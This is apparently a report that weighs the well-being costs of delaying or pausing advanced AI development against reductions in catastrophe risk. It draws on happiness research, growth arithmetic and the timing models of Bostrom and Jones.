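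Holding spending flat could delay AI progress by many years. Suppose the next important system needs 100 times as much computing power as today's. If developers keep quadrupling the computing power they use each year, they will reach that level in a little over three years. If their spending stays flat and a dollar buys twice as much computing power every two and a half years, they will need almost 17 years.

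But researchers also find ways to do more with the same chips, which wolajacy's two forces don't include. Erdil and Besiroglu once estimated that the computing power needed for a given result in image recognition halved about every nine months. At that rate, the wait would be about two years with growing investment and nearly four without it. An AI winter would probably slow this research too, since fewer people would work on it with fewer chips, so the true wait might be anywhere from four to 17 years. Pacing carries less of this risk than a full halt, because companies would still have new models to sell, which would give investors a reason to keep funding them.

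A pause could also last because governments chose to keep it. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for what was meant to be three months. They never restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. A commenter on *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026) cites nuclear power as a warning about the politics of an AI pause.

Other pauses ended quickly. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. They resumed under safety rules within a couple of years, and by 1982 patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria. In 2014 the American government stopped funding some experiments that might make viruses more dangerous, then allowed funding again in 2017, subject to review. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again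 by July 1, as Lawfare reported in October. That episode is weak evidence because it interrupted the use of finished models but left the company free to develop new ones.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks the fear of a permanent pause is badly exaggerated (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026). She considers the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time to be low, and compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to be put out in case they can never get warm again. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe, and she sees no reason to assume that a future society will be less able than ours to decide what it wants.

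She is right that people would remember. The Germans remembered nuclear power too, but they could get electricity from coal, gas and wind, so few households noticed what they had given up. Existing and narrow AI could have a similar effect. The more these systems delivered during a pause, the less pressure voters would feel to end it, although people would also lose less by keeping it.

Rivalry between countries makes a permanent pause harder to sustain. A country that resumed AI development while the others waited could become much richer and more powerful, whereas reopening an old reactor never offered a country that advantage. Carlsmith doubts that governments could sustain a halt for decades, because many actors could develop AI, a new government might leave the agreement, and research on better algorithms is hard to police. A permanent worldwide ban therefore seems much less likely than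 one that collapses after some years.

That is less comforting to people now alive than to humanity as a whole. Grace is talking about an "extremely long time". A twenty-year pause would not be permanent, but a 70-year-old woman with arthritis would probably die before it ended.

How a pause is meant to end therefore matters a lot. In Irving's version, the company resumes training if its example does not persuade others to pause. Lifland would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing to China, if negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race. Both conditions cover a pause that other developers refuse to join, but not when to end a pause that works. Carlsmith prefers rules that apply at each new level of capability and let developers continue once they meet the standard. He warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety, which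 might prolong a pause after the benefits of waiting had shrunk.

Even a small chance of a very long pause adds a lot to the expected delay. If a two-year pause has a 5 percent chance of lasting thirty years, its expected length is

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.4 years,

or 70 percent more than planned. With a 1 percent chance, it is under 2.3 years. Germany's three-month shutdown, which never ended, suggests that the larger figure is not absurd. A law that expired unless legislators voted to renew it would lower the risk, because a pause could then no longer continue simply because nobody had got round to ending it.

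## How much well-being would a delay of one, five or ten years cost?

Suppose AI raised growth in income per person from 3 percent a year to 10. Someone with 30 years to live would lose about as much well-being from a one-year delay as they would gain from having their income doubled for three years. If AI raised growth to only 4 percent, the loss would be about a seventh as large. Both figures depend on how much better people's lives become as they get richer, which economists have argued about for fifty years.

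### What a doubling of income is worth

Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being:

W = a + b × ln(Y)

W is well-being, Y is income, b measures how strongly well-being responds to income, and a covers everything else. Raising one person's income from $1,000 to $2,000 a year then adds as much well-being as raising another's from $50,000 to $100,000.

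The main evidence comes from the Gallup World Poll, which asks people to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) analyses 1.5 million answers from 158 countries, comparing people in the same country and year and adjusting for age, health, education and employment. It estimates that b, the rise in steps for each one-unit rise in the natural log of income, is about 0.4, so doubling someone's income goes with a rise of about 0.28 steps. At that rate, income has to grow twelvefold to lift a person by one step.

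Such comparisons can mislead, because cheerful people may find it easier to earn money. Oparina and colleagues point out that their unadjusted estimate, 0.4 steps per doubling, is close to the results of studies of identical twins in China and lottery winners in Sweden. A lottery win doesn't depend on the winner's mood, so money itself probably causes much of the difference. But when Oparina and colleagues used surveys that followed the same people for years in Britain, Australia and Germany, the effect within each person was only a quarter to a half as large as the difference between people in those surveys.

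Some economists think extra income loses its value faster than the logarithm implies. They use a more general formula:

W = Y^(1−η) ÷ (1−η)

With a higher η (eta), extra income loses value faster as people get richer. The logarithm is the case where η is 1. If η is 1.5, each doubling of income is worth about 30 percent less than the one before. A commenter on *GDP per capita in 2050*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, puts η at about 1.5 and notes that the charity evaluator GiveWell uses 1.59 in one calculation. Economists often infer η from behaviour, such as how much people pay for insurance.

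The Gallup answers don't support the steeper formula. Within countries, doubling income has about as large an effect on satisfaction in rich countries as in poor ones, and people in the top quarter of the world's incomes are more satisfied than even the logarithmic formula predicts.

### Is there a point where money stops helping?

With growth of 10 percent a year, income would be 17 times as high after 30 years, and an American who now earns $60,000 would earn about $1 million. A delay would matter much less if extra money stopped improving people's lives well below that income.

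Many scholars used to think that well-being stopped rising with national income somewhere between $8,000 and $25,000 per person. *Subjective Well‐Being and Income* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2013) found no sign of such a limit in several international surveys. Across 155 countries in the Gallup data, the same percentage difference in income went with a larger difference in satisfaction above $15,000 per person than below it.

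Researchers separately disagreed about whether day-to-day mood keeps improving as income rises. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' emotional well-being stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 the researcher Matthew Killingsworth reported that it kept rising well beyond $200,000, based on phone prompts asking 33,391 employed Americans how they felt. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator.

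*Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) confirmed that average happiness keeps rising with the logarithm of income. Happiness levels off at around $100,000 only for the least happy 15 to 20 percent, who may be suffering from things that money can't fix, such as bereavement or clinical depression. Among the happiest 30 percent, it rises faster above $100,000. Kahneman and Deaton had relied on yes-or-no questions, which could identify unhappy people but couldn't separate the contented from the very happy.

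The effect on mood is small, though. Typical happiness differed by about 5 points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Each of the four doublings in that range corresponds to about 0.12 points on a ten-point scale, less than half the effect on the Gallup ladder. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as a headache. For someone with frequent migraines, an effective treatment could improve daily life more than a very large pay rise.

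Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires* describes a later study by Killingsworth in which the very rich rated their lives close to 6 on a seven-point scale, compared with just above 4 for people on low incomes. But today's millionaires are also much richer than the people around them, an advantage people wouldn't gain if everyone's income grew 17-fold.

### When a whole country gets richer

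In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become lastingly happier as the country grew richer. Other researchers later reported the same pattern elsewhere, and it became known as the Easterlin paradox. If it holds everywhere, even a huge AI boom might do little for well-being, in which case people would lose little by waiting for it.

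Oparina and colleagues followed countries from 2009 to 2019 to test whether people become more satisfied as national income rises. In low-income countries they did, even after the researchers allowed for changes in health, social support, freedom and corruption. The results for middle-income countries were mixed. High-income countries showed no statistically significant link, but this is weak evidence that growth has no effect there. Before the researchers allowed for social conditions, their central estimate for these countries was a gain of about 0.8 steps in satisfaction per doubling of income, with a margin of error wide enough to include zero.

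The latest defence of the paradox, *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026), objects that such short periods mostly capture recessions and recoveries. People become less happy when the economy shrinks and recover when it grows again, but this is weak evidence about the long run. Nigeria's income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet life satisfaction fell. India's economy also grew fast, but its people did not become happier. Easterlin and O'Connor studied up to 123 countries and found no significant long-run link between growth and happiness in either richer or poorer countries.

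O'Connor adds that even on their largest estimate, an extra percentage point of growth would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. Over that time, the extra growth would make people 2.7 times richer than they would otherwise be. The estimate therefore implies a gain of about 0.7 points per doubling of income, more than twice the 0.28 from the Gallup comparison of individuals. If AI added seven percentage points to growth, happiness would rise by a point in about 15 years. The disagreement is therefore over whether the long-run link exists, since the effect would be considerable if it did.

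Brookings' *Debunking the Easterlin Paradox Again* argues that Easterlin found no link in earlier work only because he and his co-authors combined surveys that asked different questions, including a Japanese one about people's "circumstances at home". This objection applies less to the newer studies, which use longer survey series with more similar questions.

Growth seems to raise happiness under conditions that advanced AI might undermine. O'Connor cites research in which growth was more likely to go with rising happiness if inequality was not increasing and people continued to trust one another. Easterlin thought that full employment and a good safety net made countries happier. An AI boom that put many people out of work and enriched the owners of machines could therefore do little for happiness.

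### What happens when poor people receive cash

Experiments with cash avoid some of these problems, because researchers can compare people who received money with similar people who didn't. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers* (McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen, 2022) combined 45 studies of 116,999 people in low- and middle-income countries, and found a small but statistically significant improvement in well-being and mental health after two years on average. The improvement was about a tenth of a standard deviation, or a little over 0.2 steps on the Gallup ladder in a typical low-income country, and it was greater for larger payments.

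In large randomised trials in East Africa, one-off payments from the charity GiveDirectly raised well-being by 0.07 to 0.24 standard deviations. This is good evidence that money improves poor people's lives. It is weaker evidence about the effects of an economic boom, because some recipients may have felt better partly from having more than their neighbours, and two years may be too short for people to get fully used to their new income.

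0.28 steps per doubling seems a reasonable central estimate for poor countries, but it could easily be two or three times too high for rich countries.

### Adding up the lost income

The following calculation is original and uses assumed growth rates, so it is not a forecast. The assumptions are that incomes grow by 3 percent a year without advanced AI and by 10 percent with it, and that people have 30 years left to live.

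If the boom starts a year late, income grows by 3 percent in the first year when it could have grown by 10. Afterwards it grows equally fast but from a lower base. It stays about 6 percent lower than it would have been, or, put the other way round, it would have been about 7 percent higher without the delay. In doublings, the gap is

log₂(1.10 ÷ 1.03) = 0.095.

A gap of one full doubling that lasted a year would be one lost "year of doubled income". For a delay of D years and a remaining life of T years, the total loss is

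0.095 × (D × T − D²/2).

The last term allows for the gap opening gradually during the delay. For a one-year delay, the bracket comes to 29.5 and the loss is 2.8 years of doubled income. The loss rises to 13 years for a five-year delay and 24 years for a ten-year delay. At 0.28 steps per doubling, a one-year delay would lower a person's average position on the ladder over the 30 years by less than 0.03 steps, and a ten-year delay would lower it by 0.22.

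The loss is much smaller if the boom is smaller. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected very rapid AI progress to raise growth in 2050 by about one percentage point. If AI raises growth from 3 percent to 4 percent, people would lose only 0.4 years of doubled income from a one-year delay and 3.5 years from a ten-year delay.

The boom could also be large but brief. If growth is 10 percent for ten years and then returns to 3 percent, people end up nearly twice as rich as they would have been without AI. A one-year delay postpones that gain by a year, so they lose the equivalent of 0.9 years of doubled income.

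In poor countries, the boom may start late even without a delay. If adoption lags by ten years, someone there can expect only 20 years of boom, and would lose 1.9 years of doubled income from a one-year delay, about two-thirds of the loss in a rich country. If adoption lags by 20 years, they would lose 0.9 years of doubled income. With that 20-year lag, a ten-year delay would push the boom past the end of their life, so it would be as bad for them as a permanent ban.

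### Habit, comparison and lost jobs

People get used to higher incomes. In an extreme version of this idea, they compare their income only with what it was five years ago. A boom still makes them happier for as long as it lasts, because each year they are much richer than they were five years before. But a delay matters less, because once the delayed boom has lasted five years, people feel as good as they would have without the delay. Under this assumption, the loss from a one-year delay is 0.5 years of doubled income instead of 2.8.

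They also compare themselves with others. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2009), in *Does Relative Income Matter?*, concluded that other people's incomes reduce the happiness that people in advanced countries get from their own. They think this helps to explain why happiness has been flat for decades in the United States and Germany. A simple way to include it is

W = a + b × [ln(Y) − k × ln(Ȳ)],

where Ȳ is the average income of the people someone compares themselves with, and k measures how much the comparison matters. If k is 0.5 and everyone's income doubles, each person gains half as much as they would from doubling their income alone, so a delay costs half as much too. If k is 1, nobody gains anything from general growth, as in the strictest version of the Easterlin paradox. That seems unlikely in poor countries, where extra income pays for food, school and medicine whatever the neighbours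 earn.

Losing a job harms people beyond the lost wages. In the Gallup data, unemployed people rate their lives 0.45 steps lower than others with the same income, health and education. An unemployed person would need about three times the income to make up for that.

Suppose AI puts a fifth of adults out of work as soon as it arrives, and they never find anything else that gives them a sense of purpose. Average satisfaction falls by 0.09 steps, and average income has to be 25 percent higher than it would be without AI to compensate. That takes about three and a half years if income grows by 10 percent a year, and 23 years if it grows by 4 percent. In the slower case, a one-year delay would reduce well-being very little, and over 30 years people would be better off if advanced AI never came.

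The true effect of mass unemployment could be larger or smaller. People in countries where unemployment is 10 percentage points higher are about 0.2 to 0.5 steps less satisfied on average. That is at least five times what the unemployed people's own losses would explain, possibly because those still in work fear for their jobs, or because such countries have other problems. The effect could be smaller because much of the pain of unemployment today may come from stigma and from looking for work without finding it. Many retired people enjoy living without jobs, and a society in which few people had to work might come to treat everyone more like pensioners.

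### The same sum for illness

According to the Global Burden of Disease study, illness costs the average person about a ninth of a year of full health each year. Suppose treatments developed with AI begin to reach patients in ten years and take another ten to halve that loss, while ordinary medicine makes no difference. From then on, each person regains an eighteenth of a year lived with disability (YLD) every year. A delay of D years makes everyone wait D years longer for this, so the loss is

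D ÷ 18 YLDs.

The loss from a one-year delay is equivalent to about three weeks of full health per person. It rises to a little over three months for a five-year delay and nearly seven months for a ten-year delay.

Individual losses would vary widely around these averages. Someone already in good health would lose almost nothing, while the woman in the earlier example would lose almost five months of full health in the first year her cure is delayed.

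The Gallup data allow a rough comparison between illness and income. People with a health problem that stops them doing what others their age normally do stand 0.50 steps lower than healthy people with similar incomes. That equals the effect of 1.8 doublings of income, or having three and a half times as much. If the cure for such a problem comes a year late, the patient loses the equivalent of about 1.8 years of doubled income through illness. With the same delay, they lose another 2.8 through lower income if AI brings growth of 10 percent. If it brings 4 percent, they lose only 0.4 that way, far less than through illness.

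### Do poor people lose more?

Under logarithmic utility, the same percentage rise in income adds the same amount of well-being for rich and poor people. A 10 percent rise therefore benefits someone living on $2 a day, who gains 20 cents, as much as someone living on $64 a day, who gains $6.40. The boom would probably reach poor countries later, so poor people would lose less from a delay than rich people.

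Anyone who thinks poor people have a special claim to faster AI needs a further assumption, such as that the value of an extra dollar falls faster as income rises. With η at 1.5, doubling income is worth 5.7 times as much to the person on $2 as to the person on $64. The poorer person then loses nearly four times as much well-being from a one-year delay, even if the boom reaches them ten years later. But the life-satisfaction data give little reason to believe that the value of extra money falls that fast.

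The other option is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to someone worse off. This is a moral judgement, so surveys can't confirm or refute it. Its effect on the result depends on the weights. People in low-income countries place themselves at 4.5 on the ladder on average, and people in high-income countries at 6.7. If a benefit's weight is inversely proportional to the recipient's position on the ladder, a poor person's loss counts about one and a half times as much as a rich person's. That almost exactly cancels the effect of the ten-year lag, so a one-year delay would be about equally bad for rich and poor people.

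With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar a day does as much for someone living on $2 a day as an extra $32 does for someone living on $64, so there is a strong case for rich people to share their money with poor people. If AI made rich countries much richer and they gave away more than they do today, poor people could lose far more from a delay than estimated here.

### A trillion dollars from a tenth of a point

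A very small change in growth can be worth a lot of money when many people share it for a long time. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (April 2026), Clancy imagines that American income per person grows by 2.1 percent instead of the usual 2 percent for one year, after which growth returns to 2 percent. Clancy is an economist at the funder Coefficient Giving, where he works on speeding up progress.

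American output is about $90,000 per person, so the extra tenth of a point is worth $90. The country stays slightly richer afterwards, and the average American has about 25 years until retirement:

$90 × 25 years × 340 million people = $765 billion.

Clancy adds a gain in life expectancy of 1.8 days, which he values at $479 billion, for a total of about $1.2 trillion. Only the other $765 billion is comparable with the income losses above, because the $479 billion comes from longer lives. The $765 billion comes to $2,250 per American over 25 years, which adds about as much to each person's well-being as 13 days on a doubled income.

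Séb Krier (2026), who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, applied the article to pauses in AI development. He wrote that a pause would give up enormous value over time, leave more people in absolute poverty and cause needless deaths. He allowed that some version of a pause might be worth considering in some circumstances, but thought delaying technology should require a high standard of evidence.

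Clancy's simple method seems to support Krier, since it implies that losing seven points of growth for one year would cost Americans about $54 trillion. But in Clancy's example the economy grows faster for a short time and stays richer afterward, whereas a pause in AI would postpone the faster growth. If the AI boom eventually levels off, the economy would make up most of the lost ground, and the loss would last years instead of generations. Krier's argument is stronger if AI raises growth permanently.

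The claim about absolute poverty also needs separate evidence, since Clancy's calculation covers only Americans and assumes they share the gains broadly. Happier Lives Institute's *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* raises a further problem for the wider movement to speed up progress, which is that faster growth may not make people happier, even when they all share in it, if the Easterlin paradox is right.

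How much of the trillion dollars would go to people now alive depends heavily on who is counted. Clancy's simple calculation counts only living Americans. His fuller model also gives $1.2 trillion, but it includes people not yet born and gives less weight to benefits further in the future. Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026) gives the model's time span as 300 years.

Much of such a total goes to people who have not been born. In a rough calculation where the population stays constant, everyone lives to 80, and the economy remains 0.1 percent richer for 300 years, each year's gain is equally large under logarithmic utility. Future people then receive 87 percent of the value if later benefits count in full, 67 percent if those benefits are discounted at 1 percent a year, and 38 percent at 3 percent a year. Someone who cares only about people alive today should therefore cut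 a 300-year estimate by roughly 40 to 90 percent before using it to argue against a pause.

Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) points out that, over such long periods, reaching every stage of progress a year earlier is a lasting gain only if humanity's end doesn't also come a year earlier. Most people now alive can benefit from progress only until they die, so earlier prosperity is a real gain for them unless AI itself kills them.

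### How the results compare

The table shows the loss for one person over 30 years. Every row except the last is in years of doubled income. Multiplying these figures by 0.28 converts them to steps on the Gallup ladder. Growth without advanced AI is 3 percent in every row.

| What AI does | 1-year delay | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | AI never comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% for good | 2.8 | 13 | 24 | 43 |
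| Growth of 4% for good | 0.4 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| Growth of 10% for ten years, then 3% | 0.9 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 24 |
| Growth of 10%, after a ten-year lag | 1.9 | 8.3 | 14 | 19 |
| Growth of 10%, after a 20-year lag | 0.9 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Growth of 10%, steeper utility (η = 1.5) | 1.8 | 8.3 | 15 | 28 |
| Growth of 10%, comparison halves the gain | 1.4 | 6.5 | 12 | 21 |
| Growth of 10%, people adapt within five years | 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 13 |
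| Growth of 4%, a fifth of adults lose their jobs | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −3.4 (a gain) |
| Illness halved after 20 years, in YLDs | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

The growth rate matters more than every other assumption but one. Raising it from 4 to 10 percent makes the loss from any delay almost seven times as large, while even complete adaptation within five years would shrink the loss by a smaller factor. The exception is the strictest version of the Easterlin paradox, which would reduce every loss from lower income in the table to zero and leave only the losses from illness.

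## How much risk could a better quality of life justify?

Someone could lose as much well-being from a ten-year delay as they would gain from 24 years of doubled income, or almost none, depending on how AI affects economic growth. Whether a delay is worth that loss depends on how much it lowers catastrophe risk, the probability that advanced AI kills everyone or nearly everyone at its launch. Someone who dies in a catastrophe loses all their remaining years, including those that would have been worth living without AI's benefits.

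Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence weighs these losses against each other for people now alive, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die. That comparison relies on his hope that AI would greatly lengthen lives. If AI only made life better, a closer comparison would be surgery for chronic pain, which might kill a patient who could have lived for decades without it.

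### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence today or never do. Quality of life is q₀ without it and q₁ after a successful launch, and the share of people who die each year is m₀ or m₁. At a constant death rate m, a person can expect to live 1/m more years, so a rate of 2.5 percent gives 40 years. If x is the catastrophe risk, launching gives people more expected well-being when

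(1 − x) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀,

which is the same as

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

In Bostrom's main case, a successful launch raises life expectancy to 1,400 years, and the limit is 97 percent even if life gets no better. To see what quality alone could justify, set m₁ equal to m₀. The death rates cancel, leaving

x < 1 − q₀/q₁.

If a successful launch would make life twice as good, launching beats never launching at any risk of immediate death below 50 percent. Bostrom thinks few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, and they would probably feel much the same about doubling the quality of those years. He allows for this caution by letting each extra quality-adjusted year add a little less value than the one before. With the middle value he takes from health economics for this adjustment, the limit for doubled quality falls from 50 to 40 percent.

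Doubling quality of life is also a lot to expect, although Bostrom calls it a "small quality difference". On the usual health scale from 0 to 1, nobody above 0.5 can double their score. The table applies the quality-only rule to some of the gains discussed earlier. The calculations are original to this report and assume that any cure works from launch day.

| What a successful launch does | Highest risk worth taking, compared with never launching |
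|---|---|
| Halves the average burden of illness | 6% |
| Ends all illness, for someone in average health | 11% |
| Cures a condition of severity 0.4 | 40% |
| Raises income growth from 3% to 10%, rich country | 5–6% |
| Raises income growth from 3% to 10%, poor country | 8% |
| Makes life twice as good | 50% |
| Makes life ten times as good | 90% |

In the income rows, quality of life is measured on the Gallup ladder, the bottom of the ladder counts as no better than death, and each person has 30 more years to live. The boom raises people by an average of 0.4 steps over those years. People in a rich country would otherwise average about 6.9, so the gain is small compared with what they would lose by dying. If life at step 2 were no better than death, the limits would rise to about 8 percent in rich countries and 13 percent in poor ones.

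Bostrom could fairly reply that a ten-step ladder can't measure a life far better than anyone has imagined. But then the case for taking a large risk depends on benefits nobody has evidence for, rather than on higher incomes and cures for known diseases.

### Waiting for a safer launch

Developers could also launch later, once the technology is safer. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work reduces the risk at a steady rate r. The drawbacks of waiting are that some people die before the launch and that people may care less about later benefits. The yearly death rate and the discount rate add up to k.

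The following rule for quality alone is an original derivation from Bostrom's equations, with the same death rate before and after launch. Suppose the risk today is p. By waiting a year, people give up an expected (1 − p) × q₁ of better life and get q₀ of ordinary life instead. In return, safety work lowers the risk by about r × p. Each bit of risk removed protects an entire future at the higher quality, which is worth q₁/k. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

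r × p × q₁/k > (1 − p) × q₁ − q₀.

Solving for p shows that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

p* = k/(k + r) × (1 − q₀/q₁).

With a death rate of 2.5 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent, k is 0.055. If safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.223, and the first part of the formula is about 0.2. For a life twice as good, the second part is 0.5, so people should launch once the risk falls to about 10 percent. That takes a little over three years from a starting risk of 20 percent, and about seven years from 50 percent.

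The limit is much lower than 50 percent because people now have the option of launching later, which is better than never launching. At a risk of 20 percent, launching today is better than never launching, but launching in three years is better than either. The full model also includes longer lives, which raise the limit only from 10 percent to about 14 percent.

The next table shows how the limit changes with the speed of safety work. The time in brackets is how long people should wait if the risk starts at 20 percent.

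| Yearly fall in risk | Life 10% better | Life twice as good | Unlimited improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% (95 years) | 42% (no wait) | 85% (no wait) |
| 5% | 4.7% (28 years) | 26% (no wait) | 52% (no wait) |
| 20% | 1.8% (11 years) | 9.9% (3 years) | 20% (3 weeks) |
| 50% | 0.7% (5 years) | 3.7% (2.4 years) | 7.4% (1.4 years) |

If life would become only 10 percent better, people should wait a long time in most cases. For people alive today, a 95-year wait amounts to never launching. If life would become twice as good, the wait is short or zero in every row, either because safety work achieves too little to be worth waiting for or because it quickly makes AI safe enough to launch.

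In Bostrom's model, even an unlimited improvement in quality of life raises the limit on acceptable risk only to k/(k + r), or about 20 percent when the risk falls by a fifth each year. A better life after launch increases the loss from each year of waiting, but it increases the loss from a catastrophe in the same proportion. Once ordinary life hardly matters by comparison, people should maximise their chance of reaching the better one. When the risk is above the limit, safety work improves that chance faster than death and discounting reduce its value.

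Discounting the future favours launching sooner when AI improves quality of life. For a life twice as good, the limit on acceptable risk is 5 percent without discounting, 10 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent and 13 percent at a rate of 5 percent. The limit rises because life improves as soon as the launch succeeds, while many of the years that a safer launch would protect are far off and so count for less. When AI only lengthens life, discounting favours waiting, because the extra years come at the end.

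### How fast does safety work reduce the risk?

The formula depends heavily on r, whose value nobody knows. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. In a scenario Gan builds from the AI Futures Project's judgments, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger in 2.9 months.

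If the risk at launch fell that fast, the limit for a life twice as good would be about 1 percent, and the risk could fall from 20 percent to that limit in roughly 13 months. If the risk fell by only 1 percent a year, the limit would be 42 percent. So people who agree about how good AI would be could still accept very different risks if they disagree about how fast the risk would fall.

Gan also estimates what customers would give up for safety. Under one policy, the company first concentrates on safety research and later follows its original development path, using its growing supply of chips to keep up the pace. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose all of the value of AI services over the first two years, and 13 percent of it over the full five. The 75 percent is a pessimistic assumption, but the example shows how a modest loss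 of benefits could greatly reduce risk.

Bostrom expects r to change over time. Until an advanced system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He therefore expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, and much slower progress after that.

This pattern favours a late pause. While the risk is halving every year, launching a system that makes life twice as good is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 4 percent. Once the risk is falling by only 5 percent a year, the limit rises to 26 percent, because waiting reduces the risk by less. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also finds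 that people do better when the launch date depends on test results than when it is fixed in advance.

The plan works only if the leading developers actually pause. Bostrom notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals, so a longer pause would need their cooperation. He adds that a pause could backfire by moving development to less careful groups or to the military, or by letting chips pile up and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

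### Jones's trade between growth and survival

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studied how much extinction risk people should accept for higher incomes. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. Society decides how long to run it and should stop when

v(c) = g/δ.

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for Americans, since average consumption is about $40,000 a year and economists infer from how people treat small risks of death that they value a year of life at around $250,000.

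If the yearly risk is 1 percent, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on η, which measures how fast extra income loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, where η is 1, people must become 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of one in three. If η is 2, they must become only 57 percent richer, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is only 5, so society should never start the AI, even with logarithmic utility.

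His second model has a single risk at launch, as Bostrom's does. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting if lifespans don't change.

| η | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

When η is above 1, money can't raise well-being past a certain ceiling. With η at 2, the average American is at 6 on Jones's scale and the ceiling is 7. Bostrom's quality-only rule would put the limit on acceptable risk at 1 − 6/7, or 14 percent. Jones gets half of that because, in his model, ordinary growth would provide half of the possible gain even without AI.

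*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by Tom Houlden, later extended the model by adding the option of pausing before launch, and a correction in 2025 showed that a pause was the best choice in some cases. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) extended it to cover several ways AI might cause extinction, immediately or later. Growiec and Prettner prefer values of η above 1, at which a planner acting for everyone might refuse to develop AI unless the risk could be reduced to zero. Without a ceiling on well-being, the planner might accept the risk but would still pay a great deal to reduce it.

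A rough original calculation with the Gallup data weighs against taking large risks, even though the answers fit logarithmic utility better than a higher η, which seems to support taking them. Under logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life in years of consumption, v, is a person's well-being divided by b, the rise in steps for each one-unit rise in the log of income. The average position in rich countries is 6.7 and b is 0.4, so v is about 17, again treating the bottom of the ladder as no better than death. In low-income countries it is about 11. Both are above 10, so people should reject the AI with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk.

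The ladder yields Jones's figure of 6 only if we assume that life at step 4.3 is no better than death. The average person in a low-income country, at 4.5, would then have a life barely worth living. Jones's figure has the advantage of coming from real choices, but those choices involve small risks and provide little evidence about a one-in-three chance of extinction. The claim that each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being is therefore not enough to justify taking that chance for higher incomes.

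### Should poor and sick people want AI sooner?

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain, and some of them will not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer one. The quality-only rule gives the same result. If AI would raise everyone's quality of life to 1, someone now at 0.5 should favor launching at a risk of 10 percent, while someone at 0.9 should wait until the risk is 2 percent. Jones likewise expects poor people to be more willing to accept the risk, because extra consumption benefits them more.

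Prioritarianism strengthens this argument. The table shows the highest risk at which launching beats never launching, for a population split equally between people with well-being of 0.5 and 0.9. It compares a planner who counts everyone equally with one who counts the worse-off group's well-being double.

| Who reaches a quality of 1 | Everyone counts equally | Worse-off people count double |
|---|---|---|
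| Both groups | 30% | 37% |
| Only the better-off group | 7% | 5% |

Prioritarianism supports accepting more risk if the gains reach everyone, but less if they don't reach the worse-off group, because those people could die in a catastrophe and would gain nothing from a success.

A long lag before the benefits arrive has a similar effect. If lives in a poor country would become twice as good, but only ten years after the launch, the most people there should risk rather than never launch falls from 50 to 37 percent. With a 20-year lag, it falls to 25 percent. If the launch could instead wait for more safety work, the limit falls from 10 percent to 7 percent with a ten-year lag and 5 percent with a 20-year lag. For the income boom in the first table, a ten-year lag reduces the limit in poor countries from 8 to less than 4 percent, which is below the figure for rich countries.

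#### What people would lose

Poor people may also value their lives as highly as anyone else. They pay less to avoid danger, partly because they have less money. Jones set his formula to match Americans, and it gives strange results for much poorer people. With η at 2, it implies that life on less than about $16 a day is worse than death, which would apply to more than half of humanity. With η at 3, the threshold is about $30 a day, and around 80 percent of people live on less. People in low-income countries report less satisfaction with life than people in rich ones, but their answers don't suggest that they would be better off dead.

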